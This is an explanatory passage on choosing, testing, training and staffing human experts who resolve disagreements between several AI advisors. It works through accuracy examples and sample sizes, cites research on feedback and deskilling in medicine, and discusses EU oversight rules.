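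Two hypothetical candidates, Ruth and Daniel, each answer 200 cases alone and settle 200 disagreements among three advisors. The majority is right in 160 of the disagreements.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Solo accuracy | 85% | 70% |
| Wrong majorities overruled (of 40) | 24 | 24 |
| Right majorities overruled (of 160) | 24 | 8 |
| Split accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Gain over the vote | 0 points | +8 points |
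| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.29 | 1.90 |
| Average confidence on splits | 93% | 86% |

Ruth and Daniel correct the same number of wrong majority answers from the advisors, but Ruth also overrules three times as many right ones, which cancels her gains. Her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 13 points, while Daniel's confidence is close to his accuracy.

Ruth would have done better without seeing the advisors' answers. If she is right 85% of the time whether or not the majority is, she would have corrected 34 wrong majorities and overruled 24 right ones on her own, for a split accuracy of 85%. With the advisors' answers in front of her, she overruled just as many right majorities and accepted ten more wrong ones than she would have alone.

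She is therefore better suited to tasks where she answers first. She could break ties without seeing the AI's answer, check a sample of unanimous answers, or help establish the correct answers for future tests. Daniel is the better choice for settling disagreements when he can see the advisors' answers. He would be a poor choice for catching errors that all the advisors share or covering when the systems are down, because he would have to rely mostly on his own judgment, which is 70% accurate. If his advantage comes from knowing these particular systems, the employer should test him again whenever one of them changes.

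The test doesn't show whether Daniel has a general arbitration skill or is just better at recognising fractures than at finding them. A third set of disagreements, from a subject neither candidate knows, would help to show which, but an employer who only needs someone to settle disagreements about X-rays can skip it.

### Which cases to use, and how many

A test that used everyday cases instead of splits would hide most of the difference between Ruth and Daniel. The three independent advisors in the earlier example agree in 52% of cases, and nearly all of those answers are right. Across all cases, Ruth would score 89.6% and Daniel 93.4%, so their eight-point gap on splits would shrink to less than four points. Easy cases wouldn't help either, because a case that every candidate gets right doesn't show which candidate is better.

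The employer could also test overseers on a separate batch of cases where all the advisors agree, with the shared answer wrong in some cases and right in others. This would show who notices an error that no advisor has pointed out. Averaging the result with accuracy on cases where the advisors disagree would combine two different abilities in one score.

The number of splits matters as much as the kind. Suppose the majority is right in 80% of splits and the employer wants to recognise a candidate who would be right in 85% of them in the long run. A standard formula gives the number of splits needed:

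*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 470

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Comparing two candidates takes even more splits, about 900 each, because luck affects both scores. Recognising a candidate who is right in 90% of splits takes only about 110.

With 50 splits, a candidate whose true accuracy is 85% has a 21% chance of scoring 80% or lower, and one whose true accuracy is 80% has a 19% chance of scoring 86% or higher. Only about ten of the 50 majorities would be wrong, too few to show much about how well a candidate spots them. The employer could include more wrong majorities, but would then have to reweight the scores, and candidates might learn to distrust every majority. An afternoon's test can therefore identify people who are much better or worse than the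 vote, but it can't reliably rank the rest.

### Training with answers

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* re-analyzed 74 experiments and found that feedback was linked to better joint results. It measured *synergy*, which is how much better a person and an AI did together than the better of the two did alone. Synergy is given in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the better partner would have done better alone.

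| | People learned the correct answers | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Only where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Explanations may help people judge an AI's answer only once they have learned which kinds of explanation tend to accompany right answers. Until then, explanations may just make the AI more persuasive.

The evidence is thin, however. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from just below zero to 0.69, and the one for experiments with explanations runs from zero to 0.94. The typical study also lasted a single session, with about 30 cases and no practice, so it is weak evidence of how someone would perform after a year in the job.

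Studies of training courses have had mixed results. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, 326 doctors took a test before and after a course on using AI. Their median score rose from 62% to 85% on diagnosis, from 57% to 80% on treatment planning and from 50% to 67% on counselling patients. The effect sizes were 0.74, 0.69 and 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 usually counts as large. But the doctors took longer over each correct answer, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the course's effect from that of practice or the AI's own knowledge. Higher scores also don't show that the doctors became better at rejecting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

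General courses may therefore help an arbiter less than practice on cases where the advisors disagree. In each practice case, trainees would commit to an answer, see the advisors' answers, make a final decision and then learn the correct answer. They could also keep a running count of how many of their overrulings helped and how many hurt. Ruth would see 24 of each, which might persuade her to overrule less often. The Good Judgment Project's forecasting course took under an hour and had lasting benefits, so this training might not need to be long.

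None of these results shows whether training in one subject helps in another. To find out, researchers could have one group practise resolving disagreements between radiology systems while another spends the same time studying radiology. Both groups would then resolve disagreements between radiology systems, and between contract-review systems whose track records they had seen. If the first group did better on the contracts, it would have learned something general about judging advisors. An advantage only on the scans would mean it had learned about the radiology systems.

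### When the answers come late or never

Many oversight jobs offer no such practice, because the answers arrive late or not at all. Feedback can also be one-sided. In breast screening, arbiters who recall a woman for tests may learn within weeks whether the recall was necessary. If they dismiss an AI's warning, usually nobody investigates, so they may learn of a missed cancer only years later, if ever. Arbiters who learned only from this feedback would come to dismiss more warnings.

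Planted cases can fill part of the gap. A hospital could slip old cases with known answers into an arbiter's queue, ensure that decisions on them affect nobody, and reveal the answers afterwards. EDPS recommends regular exercises of this kind where they won't harm anyone or impair the overseers' work. AESIA is more cautious and would allow deliberate errors only in a test environment, because one in a live system could lead to a real error.

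The hospital should also plant right and wrong majorities in roughly their usual proportions. If every planted case had a wrong majority, an arbiter who overruled everything would get a perfect score, and training on them would teach people to overrule far too often. At ten planted splits a week, an arbiter would take about 11 months to complete the 470 needed to tell 80% accuracy from 85%.

Planting works only for questions that someone has already settled, and those may be easier than the ones still in dispute. Where no outcome exists, an organisation could use an expert panel's consensus as the answer, but it would then mark an arbiter wrong for noticing a mistake the whole panel had made.

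### Keeping the expertise

If good arbitration depends on domain expertise, and experts maintain theirs by solving cases, leaving the cases to AI could make them worse overseers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes this argument about ultrasound. Staff who learn the work only with AI may never become good enough without it to recognise when it is wrong, although the paper acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of such a loss among ultrasound staff.

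*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill (*deskilling*) from never acquiring it (*never-skilling*) and from absorbing the AI's mistakes (*mis-skilling*). Mis-skilling is especially dangerous in an arbiter, whose job is to catch those mistakes.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths called adenomas. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths, and compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres adopted it. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist.

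Other changes at the centres, such as in the mix of patients who had a colonoscopy without AI, could have contributed to the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

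| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly differently from before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.69, so the Norwegian doctors probably didn't have a loss that large, but a smaller one is possible. Each of them performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, too few to show the effect of years of daily reliance.

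Training with AI can also build skills that people keep when the AI is taken away. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds while an AI showed them how an expert's instruments would move. They outperformed a control group even in tests without the guidance. The result may differ from colonoscopy because this AI demonstrated a technique for trainees to copy, whereas the colonoscopy system does some of the looking for the doctor.

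A modest loss of skill could matter a great deal to an arbiter. Suppose a doctor's solo accuracy falls from 83% to 77% while three independent advisors stay at 80%. Under the earlier rule about overruling, she was right to back her own reading against a two-to-one majority before the decline, but now she should defer to the majority. She may not notice the change, because she rarely reads a scan alone any more. Regular solo tests, which the EDPS checklist includes, would reveal it. Having arbiters answer some of their daily cases before they see the advisors' answers would also reveal it and would keep them in practice.

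### Three ways to staff the job

An organisation could have one domain expert settle every disagreement among the AI advisors, or pair that expert with a specialist who knows the AI systems. It could also let a fixed rule settle most disagreements and have the expert review selected cases.

The example of three advisors who are each 80% accurate lets us compare these designs. In 1,000 cases, the advisors are unanimously right in 512 and split in 480. Suppose their joint record shows that the majority is right 90% of the time in 320 of the splits but only 60% of the time in the other 160, perhaps because an older scanner produced those images. The expert reads each case before seeing the advisors' answers and is right 85% of the time in both groups. In the paired design, the specialist tells the expert which splits are in the group where the majority is less accurate, and the expert accepts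 the majority's answer in the rest.

| Who settles the splits | Splits the expert reads | Correct decisions in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 0 | 896 |
| One expert | 480 | 920 |
| An expert and an AI specialist | 480 | 936 |
| Majority vote, with expert review of the weak group | 160 | 936 |

The expert alone beats the vote, but would do better by accepting the majority's answer in the 320 splits with stronger majorities. The specialist's knowledge makes that possible, and once the organisation has written that knowledge into a rule, it gets the same accuracy with a third of the reading. The splits with weaker majorities may also be harder for the expert. If the expert is right in 75% of those cases and 90% of the others, reviewing only the weaker majorities gives 920 correct decisions, the same number as reviewing all 480 splits.

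Having a pair discuss every disagreement is therefore worthwhile only if they catch things that a rule would miss, such as a new software fault or a patient's allergy. AESIA recommends teams that combine medical, technical and risk-management knowledge, but not every member has to look at every case. One specialist could keep the joint record for a whole hospital, watch for shared errors and tell many experts when a system changes. Pairs don't always arbitrate well. In Warren and colleagues' mammogram study, pairs of arbiters dismissed most of the AI's early warnings. But both members of each pair were breast specialists, so the study didn't test mixed teams.

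The fixed rule depends on finding a feature that identifies the weak cases. An older scanner would be easy to spot, but Chen's attempts to predict which language model would be right mostly failed. If the organisation can't find such a feature, it has to choose between reviewing every split and accepting the vote. It should also send the expert a random sample of unanimous answers to check for shared errors.

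A Swedish breast screening trial offers some evidence that a service can reduce expert reading without losing accuracy. The trial, summarised by Sánchez, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. The trial used only one AI system, so it doesn't show how a service should handle several that disagree.

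For high-risk systems in the EU, the law may also limit how much a rule can decide without human review. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the output in any situation, and AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each decision. A hospital could still make the majority's answer the default and have a doctor sign off on every case. But a doctor who approves hundreds of sound majority answers may stop checking them closely, which is the automation bias that Article 14 is meant to prevent.
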